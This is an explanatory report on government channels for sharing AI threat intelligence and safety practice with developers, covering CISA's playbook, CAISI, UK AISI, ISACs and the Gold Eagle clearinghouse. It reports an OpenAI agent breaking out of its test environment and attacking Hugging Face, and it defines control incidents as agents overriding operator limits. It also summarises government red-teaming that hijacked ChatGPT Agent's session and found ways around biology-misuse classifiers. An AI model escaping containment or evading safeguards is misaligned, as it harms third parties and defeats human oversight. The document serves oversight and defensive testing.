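# Government channels for sharing AI threat intelligence and safety practice with developers

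## What advisory channels are and which bodies run them

An advisory channel is a standing arrangement in which a public body exchanges information with companies but cannot itself punish them. American pilots have sent confidential reports of near-accidents through one since the 1970s, and cybersecurity agencies run several. Since 2023, governments have been setting up these channels for developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. The public body collects warnings, incident reports and safety lessons from developers and sends back intelligence, test results and guidance.

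A developer's security staff might notice a few dozen accounts asking its model to rewrite malicious code, always during office hours in one foreign time zone. The staff can read the requests, see how far the model helped, and close the accounts, but their records will not show who runs the accounts, whom the group attacks with the code, or whether the same people also use a competitor's model. An intelligence agency may have followed this group for years and know its name, who funds it and its usual targets. But it may not know that the group has started using a commercial AI model, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. If the two can share information, the developer hands over the account details and the code, the agency matches them against its files, and the developer gets back enough to recognise the group's next set of accounts. However, the developer has to share first,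 without knowing what it will receive in return or who else in government will read what it sent.

### What passes through a channel

In that case, government and developers would mostly trade threat intelligence, which is analysed information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how, and why. Both hold some of it. On the company side, CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, points to Microsoft's work with OpenAI to monitor attack activity. On the government side, it wants the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by the Chinese state. It wants this help above all from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and codebreaking. The agencies can't share some of what they know without exposing their sources, but CSET argues that they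 can still teach developers what they have learned from running facilities at several levels of security.

Incident information is different because the developer usually has it first. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, is attacked or misused, or acts outside its authorisation. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that some were disclosed only after independent researchers had discovered them.

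US agencies have since written a narrower definition for breakouts of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old legal definition, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains.

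Under that definition, an AI system's action is a control incident only if it was uninstructed. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. If an agent obeys hidden instructions that an outsider planted in a text it reads, the agencies count the action as instructed. By the same reasoning, the foreign group in the example above would produce no control incident, since it told the model what to do. A developer reporting both kinds of incident would describe them in different terms, perhaps to different offices. NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned part on cybersecurity incidents that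 involve AI and a possible companion on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Advisory channels also carry safety practice, meaning methods for testing, securing and limiting AI models, in the form of guidance, test results or direct advice. Developers hold most of the engineering knowledge, but governments have a few things that no developer could assemble itself, most clearly classified data on weapons. Government scientists can use this data to tell a developer whether its model is dangerous without showing it the data. CSET describes evaluations in which government scientists use classified datasets to judge how much a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It also describes a partnership in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, examines Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

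Companies also share such information among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, sorts what its members share into vulnerabilities (such as a way to defeat a model's safeguards), threats (attempts to break into or manipulate a model) and capabilities of concern (signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm). The Forum takes no part in compulsory incident reporting. The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority within a fixed time. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A company that fears this will consult its lawyers before sharing information.

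### What "without regulatory power" means

A public body can relate to a developer in four ways, and the phrase "without regulatory power" makes sense only to a reader who knows all four.

A government body can advise AI developers, as the October guidance does with its ten voluntary practices. It can also test models with the developer's consent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, does this under agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in the spring of 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The developer lends the model and the testers return findings, but they have no power to forbid anything based on those findings. A government body can also receive reports that a statute requires companies to submit, though it may do no more than read and file them. Finally, it can punish, which here includes investigating, fining,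 prosecuting, licensing and blocking a product, and a body that does these things is an enforcement body.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General, not that office, has the power to seek penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a single body, the European Commission's AI Office, advises developers, receives their reports of serious incidents and enforces the law against them.

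In the United States, the federal government performs all four functions, sometimes within one department. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and later lifted the ban. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among people close to the president. Although CAISI did not formally impose the ban, this may not do much to reassure a developer weighing its next testing agreement, because the department that tests its model can also take it off the market.

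The October guidance describes two reporting routes. A developer first meets its legal reporting duties, which include reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. The agencies then invite it to tell CAISI and the NSA voluntarily about the incident and about near-misses, which are events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. They ask the developer to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. One event can therefore lead to a mandatory report to one office and a voluntary, probably franker, report to another.

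### The American and British bodies

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in November 2018 and, in the defence authorisation act for 2021, added the powers that underpin the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its main exchange with industry. Companies join voluntarily. CISA says that much of the daily exchange happens over Slack and that most joint efforts involve no more than 20 organisations. It also says that participants mark what they submit with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels showing how far a recipient may share the information. The government members include the NSA, as well as the FBI and the Department of Justice, whose usual work is investigation and prosecution.

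CISA has regulatory as well as advisory duties. A 2022 law directs it to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. For AI, it has published a playbook on sharing incident information and helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Gold Eagle was launched in July 2026 as a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It is meant to reduce duplicated work among organisations scanning for and fixing the same flaws. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse is based on an executive order (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). It is unclear how central CISA will remain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that public discussion of the task force, formed that autumn,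 left out CISA. Experts told him that without the agency, the task force could struggle in its dealings with infrastructure operators.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Since the order on vocabulary, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, security guidelines, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities relevant to cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also leads the TRAINS taskforce, through which more than ten agencies were testing models together by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI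 Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

When Transformer examined the centre in July 2026, none of these duties was set out in statute, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to listen to it. Its position within the government has also become less clear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the department had said the centre would stay within NIST, and the October guidance still identifies it as part of NIST. Either way, it had about $10 million a year and no permanent head.

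The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The agency started its AI Security Center on its own initiative, and General Paul Nakasone, then the director, announced it on 28 September 2023, according to AP News' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The centre exists to turn what the agency learns from foreign intelligence into security practice that others can use. Its location matters for this work because it sits in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* describes as an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its remit, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, is the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, and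 commercial developers are involved as partners.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, without an Act of Parliament, and renamed it in February 2025. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence across its own government than CAISI does, because it contributes to regulatory regimes and works with other agencies. One of those agencies is the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The centre has no founding statute and works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which sets out what GCHQ may do. It gives advice and helps victims of attacks, while separate regulators decide whether to fine them.

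Several other governments have copied the institute model in different legal forms. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute has since published a framework for responding to AI incidents, which treats incidents as inevitable and focuses on whether an operator can observe and contain a system that behaves abnormally. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute, founded in November 2024 under the federal industry department, shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American one, which often causes confusion. Australia announced in November 2025 that it would open its own institute in early 2026.

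### Where the channels came from

These bodies have two separate origins. The older dates to May 1998, when President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure and encouraged private industry to create centres to share threat information. Banks and other financial firms opened one in 1999, and other sectors followed. Each centre, called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), is a member organisation through which companies in one sector warn each other. Government is a partner but not a member. CISA still uses the ISACs to spread its warnings. AI developers have no long-established ISAC of their own, though a bipartisan group of senators suggested in 2024 that one might be appropriate.

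The newer bodies, the AI safety institutes, date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the British and American institutes were established. A year later the United States convened a network of such institutes in San Francisco. ISACs developed so that members could warn each other about attacks they had seen, whereas the institutes developed to test AI products, often before anyone has misused them. The two kinds of organization have different habits, contacts and legal protections, and proposals for AI tend to start from one or the other.

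### Four views and what divides them

One group of proposals would extend existing cybersecurity channels to AI developers, mainly through CISA or a new AI ISAC, and broaden the existing legal protections to cover them. A second group would build on the technical institutes, arguing that a body that tests models has something to offer developers and can judge what they tell it. A third would give the intelligence agencies the leading role. Its supporters argue that if the most valuable knowledge is secret, developers need cleared staff and a classified exchange. A fourth would legally require companies to report their worst news, on the view that they will not volunteer it.

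The disagreement is over three questions. What does the law protect when a developer shares information, and could that information later be used as evidence against the developer? Does voluntary sharing deliver useful information in time for someone to act on it? And can a government keep its advice separate from its own enforcement? All three were open questions in Washington in late 2026. The White House task force, which has 120 days to produce recommendations, met on 12 November. According to CNA, its members discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main American statute that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire the following month.

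## The case for extending cyber-threat sharing to AI developers

American banks and many other industries already warn each other about cyberattacks through their ISACs. Their security staff know whom to call at CISA and use standard labels on what they send, and their lawyers know which law protects them when they share. Supporters of adding AI developers to this system argue that it already has nearly everything the developers need, and that the government would spend years recreating it if it started over for AI.

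An AI model is a set of files on servers, and a thief who wants those files will probably steal an engineer's password or exploit an unpatched machine, as he would at a bank. Proponents therefore argue that the people who investigate break-ins at banks can investigate this kind of theft too. They also argue that existing channels already reach the people who need warnings. If a criminal group starts using a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to hospitals, the hospitals have to hear about it. They already read their sector's ISAC bulletins, and few would think to check the website of an AI testing institute.

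The existing bodies also have people's trust, which a new one would have to earn. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that security researchers, software vendors and volunteer maintainers of open-source code have built up decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws to whoever can fix them. Moussouris was objecting to the Treasury's role in a newer scheme, but her objection would apply to any newcomer. There may also be little time to spare. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, and in March the security firm Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop.

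### How CISA's playbook works

CISA tested the idea in 2024 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary exchange with industry. The collaborative held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. The first was a four-hour session in Reston, Virginia, in June. According to CISA, participants responded to a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it across their organisations. At the second, in San Francisco that September, the agency tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. About 150 people from companies, federal agencies and foreign governments took part in the two exercises.

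CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the organisers wanted to find out what a conventional cyber incident report would miss. After an ordinary break-in, investigators look for the attacker's internet addresses and a copy of the malicious code. After an attack on an AI system, they may also need to know which version of the model was running, what the attacker typed into it and what the model produced.

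In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system it enables, or information stored on either. Stealing a model, tampering with it or knocking it offline could all qualify. This is roughly the usual definition of a cyber incident, applied to AI systems.

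A company that wants to share information with CISA starts with one of two checklists. One is for activity it has noticed and thinks others should know about, such as a new pattern of suspicious behaviour. The other is for a particular incident or vulnerability, for which CISA asks how the company found out, which models and other systems are affected, what technical traces there are, who has been harmed and what the company has done so far. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can leave out anything it doesn't know or would rather not disclose. Analysts need the checklists to compare reports. If one developer describes an attacker by his account names and another describes him by the requests he typed, analysts may not realise that both reports are about the same person.

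The company then marks its report with one of the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only named recipients may see the information, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Amber limits it to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green allows sharing within a trusted community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. A developer that has found spies in its network might mark its full account red and a list of the spies' internet addresses green, so that other companies can block those addresses.

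The colours have no legal force and work only if everyone respects them. In October 2026, news of a flaw called php2shell got out a day before the agreed date. Hackaday reports a complaint by the internet company Akamai that a researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before there was a patch, and that attackers began trying it before most administrators knew they had anything to fix. A developer that shares a weakness in its own model also takes the risk that any recipient could leak it.

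CISA also allows sharing without attribution, in which the agency passes on information without naming the company that supplied it. This makes it less embarrassing to report an attack. It probably protects AI developers less well than it protects banks, because there are thousands of banks but only a handful of companies that train the most advanced models. A competitor might recognise one of these companies from a description of its product.

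CISA staff handle a report in four steps. They aggregate it, comparing it with other reports to look for a pattern. They validate it by checking the details with the company or with others. They enrich it with what the government already knows. In the case of the foreign group that kept office hours, an intelligence agency could supply a name at this step. Then they act, which may mean warning other companies, publishing an advisory, helping the software's owner repair it, or working with other agencies against the attackers. CISA says it may do these things but doesn't commit to any of them in a given case, so a company that shares has no assurance of getting anything back.

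One of the playbook's examples is the real case of MathGPT, a small public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer math questions. In early 2023, a researcher got into parts of the site's server that were meant to be closed to users and found the secret key that charged GPT-3 use to the site's account. He could have used the key to exhaust the site's budget, and he was also able to make the site stop responding. He told Streamlit, which hosted the site, and the people behind MathGPT, and they blocked certain inputs and replaced the key.

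Suppose the people behind MathGPT had also gone to CISA. They would have filled in the checklist for a specific incident, named GPT-3 and Streamlit as the systems involved, and perhaps marked the report amber until the weakness was fixed. CISA's analysts could have searched earlier reports for other sites built the same way, asked Streamlit and OpenAI to confirm the details, and asked other agencies whether anyone with worse intentions was already exploiting the weakness. CISA could then have warned the owners of similar sites and published general advice, without naming MathGPT. The warning would have been the agency's most useful contribution, because the researcher had no easy way to find everyone who had made the same mistake.

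It is an easy case, though, because the intruder meant no harm, the damage was small, and nobody had much reason to keep quiet. A developer that had just lost its most valuable model to a foreign government would have the same checklist but far more to lose by filling it in.

The playbook also has a gap that matters more for AI than for any other technology. CISA expressly excludes AI safety risks, which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. If a model gives someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, that may be the most serious thing its developer could report, but the playbook doesn't cover it because nobody has broken into anything and the model's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved both security and safety. Hugging Face was the victim of a cyberattack and could have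 reported it with the existing checklist. OpenAI's information concerned how its own agents broke out of a test, which is largely a question of safety.

CISA could rewrite the playbook to cover such events. But its analysts would then have to judge reports about how models behave, and experience with network intrusions only partly prepares them for that. The October guidance, which CISA helped write, directs voluntary reports of control incidents to CAISI and the NSA instead.

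### A new centre for AI, or the ones that exist

Developers can use the playbook to report to CISA, but they still have no ISAC of their own for exchanging information with each other and with the industries that use their models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. The centre would share intelligence about threats to AI security across the country's critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

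The argument for a technology-wide centre is that products in every sector now run on the same few models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that a flaw in one model may turn up in dozens of products and services built on it. A bank might notice its customer-service chatbot revealing account details and report this to the financial ISAC. In the same week, a hospital might tell the health ISAC that its appointment system has revealed patients' names. If both run on the same model, each ISAC has a single odd incident and neither can see the cause. A centre that included the developer could connect the two reports, and the developer could repair the model once for everybody.

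In February 2026 the AI information-sharing centre was still a proposal. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told an industry conference that a draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among agencies. There were "a couple of different options" and no timetable. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private bodies and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. It is unclear how far the memo has progressed since February.

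That balance is hard to find because companies normally run their own ISACs, but the AI-ISAC started as a White House instruction to a federal department. Developers may treat an ISAC run by officials as one more agency to be careful with, but if they run it themselves, they decide how much the government learns. Andersen said he wanted to get the arrangement right so that the industry would not later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group".

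The most direct objection came from the IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, which responded to the Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The IT-ISAC welcomed the attention but said the country did not need another ISAC. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has proposed an ISAC for phishing or custom-made malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats to its members together and tells them which to deal with first. If AI threats went to a separate centre, someone would have to combine its information with information on other threats to set those priorities.

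The IT-ISAC also said that nothing was stopping the government from sharing any specific intelligence it had about AI-driven threats. The government already had trusted procedures for sending sensitive material to the ISACs, and they could send material back. The IT-ISAC's members regularly discussed AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and the ISACs shared information with one another through a national council. Each sector's centre also knew how a given threat would affect its members, which a general AI centre would have to learn.

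The IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. But it makes a good point about intelligence, because officials who hold back a warning to protect a source will hold it back from a new centre too. Existing ISACs can evidently adapt as well. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, takes part in Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, and plans to pass on whatever is relevant to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

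The comparison with phishing is weaker. There is no company that an ISAC could ask to stop phishing, whereas the few companies that own the most capable models can search their records for misuse and close the accounts involved. A warning about misuse is therefore most useful in an exchange that includes those companies. Developers are technology companies, so a general IT centre such as the IT-ISAC may be enough for stolen passwords and unpatched servers. It is less clear that such a centre would have the time or the specialists for a problem that only a handful of its members can do anything about, such as a new way round a model's safeguards.

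### The developers' own exchange

Developers already have something like the parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers capabilities of concern as well as vulnerabilities and threats, so a developer that found its model unexpectedly good at biology could warn its competitors. CISA's playbook would not cover such a finding.

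This exchange has some advantages over any government-run channel. The members understand each other's systems, and no prosecutor or regulator takes part. When a developer closes the accounts of the foreign group that keeps office hours, it can also ask the other members whether the same people have moved to their models, which no agency could determine alone.

But the government is not a member of the Forum. Officials learn what members have told each other only if a member chooses to tell an agency too, or if the Forum publishes something in general terms. Competitors outside the Forum have no right to the information either, nor does a hospital that relies on a member's model. Competitors who exchange information also have to consider antitrust law. The Forum makes good sense as a supplement to a public channel, but if it were the only channel, the companies would decide among themselves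 which of their problems the public authorities heard about.

### Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI finds

The federal government has gone furthest in sharing a narrower kind of information, about flaws in software. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people could fix them. Much of the world's infrastructure depends on open-source code, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. Maintainers told Cybersecurity Dive and others that they were receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports, some of them surprisingly accurate. If ten people run similar models over the same piece of code, its maintainer may get ten reports of one flaw while the code next to it goes unchecked.

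President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury thirty days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse, which became Gold Eagle, was to coordinate who scans which software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches.

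It is not easy to tell who runs the clearinghouse. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A month later CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. The Software Engineering Institute, the federally funded organisation at Carnegie Mellon that also operates CERT/CC, provides the technical platform. The Treasury seems to be in charge, while people with more experience of software flaws do much of the work.

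Suppose a developer's model searches a widely used open-source program and finds a flaw that lets an outsider take control of any machine running it. Officials said in July that anyone could report such a flaw through VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), the platform CERT/CC already used to handle these reports. CISA described the arrangement a little differently in August. Mondaq explains that, in CISA's account, Gold Eagle is an additional intake for large volumes of AI-generated findings, and people with ordinary findings should keep using VINCE.

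Next, software removes duplicate reports and helps check whether each flaw is real, because models sometimes describe flaws that don't exist. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools, including AI, analyse and rank the reports before they go to CERT/CC. If a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. In coordinated disclosure, the people responsible for the program hear about the flaw privately and get time to write a patch before the details become public.

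The report then reaches the vendor or volunteer maintainer. Gold Eagle can't force anyone to fix a flaw, but it can offer help. A White House official told The Record that a team of engineers from industry and government would sort and prioritize the flaws and work on the repairs. The last step is to tell the companies that use the software. Smaller operators stand to gain most from this, according to Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A town's water department has nobody who could find such a flaw, and might not otherwise hear of it.

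The route was due to change again within months. CERT/CC announced on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* that CISA would launch a successor platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. People could still report to CERT/CC through the old platform, but after 17 November anyone who wanted CISA to act would have to use VINCE-NT.

All of this concerns flaws that AI finds in other software. Anyone can report flaws in the AI models themselves to the affected developers and vendors through FLARE-AI, a separate open-source platform built by researchers at the Software Engineering Institute and elsewhere. A developer that uses Gold Eagle is mostly reporting other people's mistakes, which does it little harm and may even advertise how good its model is. Many reports to Gold Eagle would therefore be weak evidence that developers would be as forthcoming about their own failures.

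Even so, companies have reasons to hesitate. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that report, and that they might hold back a flaw that has no patch. The clearinghouse needs reports of those flaws most. A White House official said the scheme would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 Act. The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic had said it would join.

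### How much the clearinghouse can do

Security specialists disagree about whether Gold Eagle was worth building. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and the government didn't need to step in. Private efforts include the Linux Foundation's Akrites, supported by Anthropic, Microsoft and others; Athena, from the security firm Chainguard; and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. Where a government role is needed, Stamos would give it to CISA, restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry. His objection to Gold Eagle, which the administration created, applies the original argument for using what already exists.

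Moussouris sees some value in the clearinghouse, but it can prevent duplicate searches only among participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. In a separate commentary, Luta Security doubts that a central body can rank repairs for everyone. At least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on prioritising security updates depend on the organisation that applies them, so a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each be right to repair the same three flaws in a different order.

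Checking whether reports are genuine may also matter less than the White House supposed. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, said that organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones as they gained experience with Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. He thought the government could help most at the end of the process, by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This seems right, because companies can find flaws and often repair them without official help, but they don't know which industries foreign intelligence services are planning to attack next. The government sometimes does, and could tell operators which patches are most urgent.

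Two practical worries remain. Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months in a scheme meant to be fast. The second worry is that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target, because a spy who got into it would not need to break into a thousand separate projects. At the launch, officials were still working on a way to distribute the information without leaks. Embargoes have failed even among well-meaning people. Hackaday reports that in the week php2shell leaked, someone also sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

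It is not yet known whether Gold Eagle has made software safer. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank reports, but it gave no figures, and no public count of confirmed flaws or delivered patches seems to have followed. In August, Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline while they still could. Without a measure of how long repairs took before July 2026, they will be unable to show that the clearinghouse made repairs faster.

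## The case for a technical institute that tests and advises

A cybersecurity channel starts work after someone notices a problem, such as a break-in, a suspicious account or a software flaw. A technical institute can start earlier. Its staff get access to a model before its public release, try to make it do harm, and tell the developer which methods worked. Supporters argue that these tests produce knowledge no incident report contains, and that developers allow them because the testers are skilled and can't punish anyone for what they find.

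The developer's report on the foreign group that kept office hours would list what the group asked for and what the model supplied. It couldn't include what a cleverer request would have produced, because nobody made one. An incident report also describes only one occasion and omits the times the same request failed. Testers can make the cleverer request hundreds of times, in different wordings, with the model's safeguards on and then off, and count how often the model complies.

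A developer takes a considerable risk in allowing this, because it hands over a product its competitors would love to see and an explanation of its defences that would help an attacker. It has little reason to accept that risk unless the testers can find something its own staff missed. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI offers additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise", according to Gold in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

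There is less evidence for the claim about punishment. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both praise the government testers' expertise and stress that the work is voluntary. Neither company says whether it would have refused a regulator the same access, though legal review would probably have taken longer.

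### One test from start to finish

The two companies' accounts together describe every stage of a test, beginning with an agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

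The developer then has to decide how much to show. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping anyone misuse biology. OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse, and let them read the reasoning written out by the AI monitors that watch for forbidden requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep trying after the point where an attacker would have lost access.

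Developers often lend the testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal to answer a question about weapons doesn't show whether the model can answer it. If it can, only the safeguards keep the answer from the public, and the testers need to test them much harder. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so the testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

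While testing ChatGPT Agent, CAISI's team found two previously unknown weaknesses. It first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but on further analysis it found that it could bypass those protections by combining the weaknesses with a way of misleading the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session in which the agent was working. The team included specialists in both ordinary software and AI. A software specialist working alone might well have dismissed the weaknesses as harmless, and an AI specialist might not have found them at all.

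CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately and privately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The British work took longer because it went through many rounds in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The rounds continued from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. It repaired some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining its classifiers, the programs that scan conversations for harmful content.

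By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find general ways around them, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Anthropic describes a similar process for the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The American and British testers found several ways around them, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one discovery led it to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type. During the most intense periods, the company and the testers were in touch every day.

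The governments left most of the last stage, publication, to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement released two weeks later, refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same.

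The companies under test therefore wrote most of the public record of what the testers found. They chose findings they had fixed or were working on, and readers can't tell whether there were others. Their accounts are good evidence that government testers can find serious weaknesses and that a willing developer can fix them quickly, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens. OpenAI also points out that UK AISI had tools and information no real attacker would have, so some of the failures it found would have been much harder for anyone else to find.

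### CAISI's agreements and the agencies behind them

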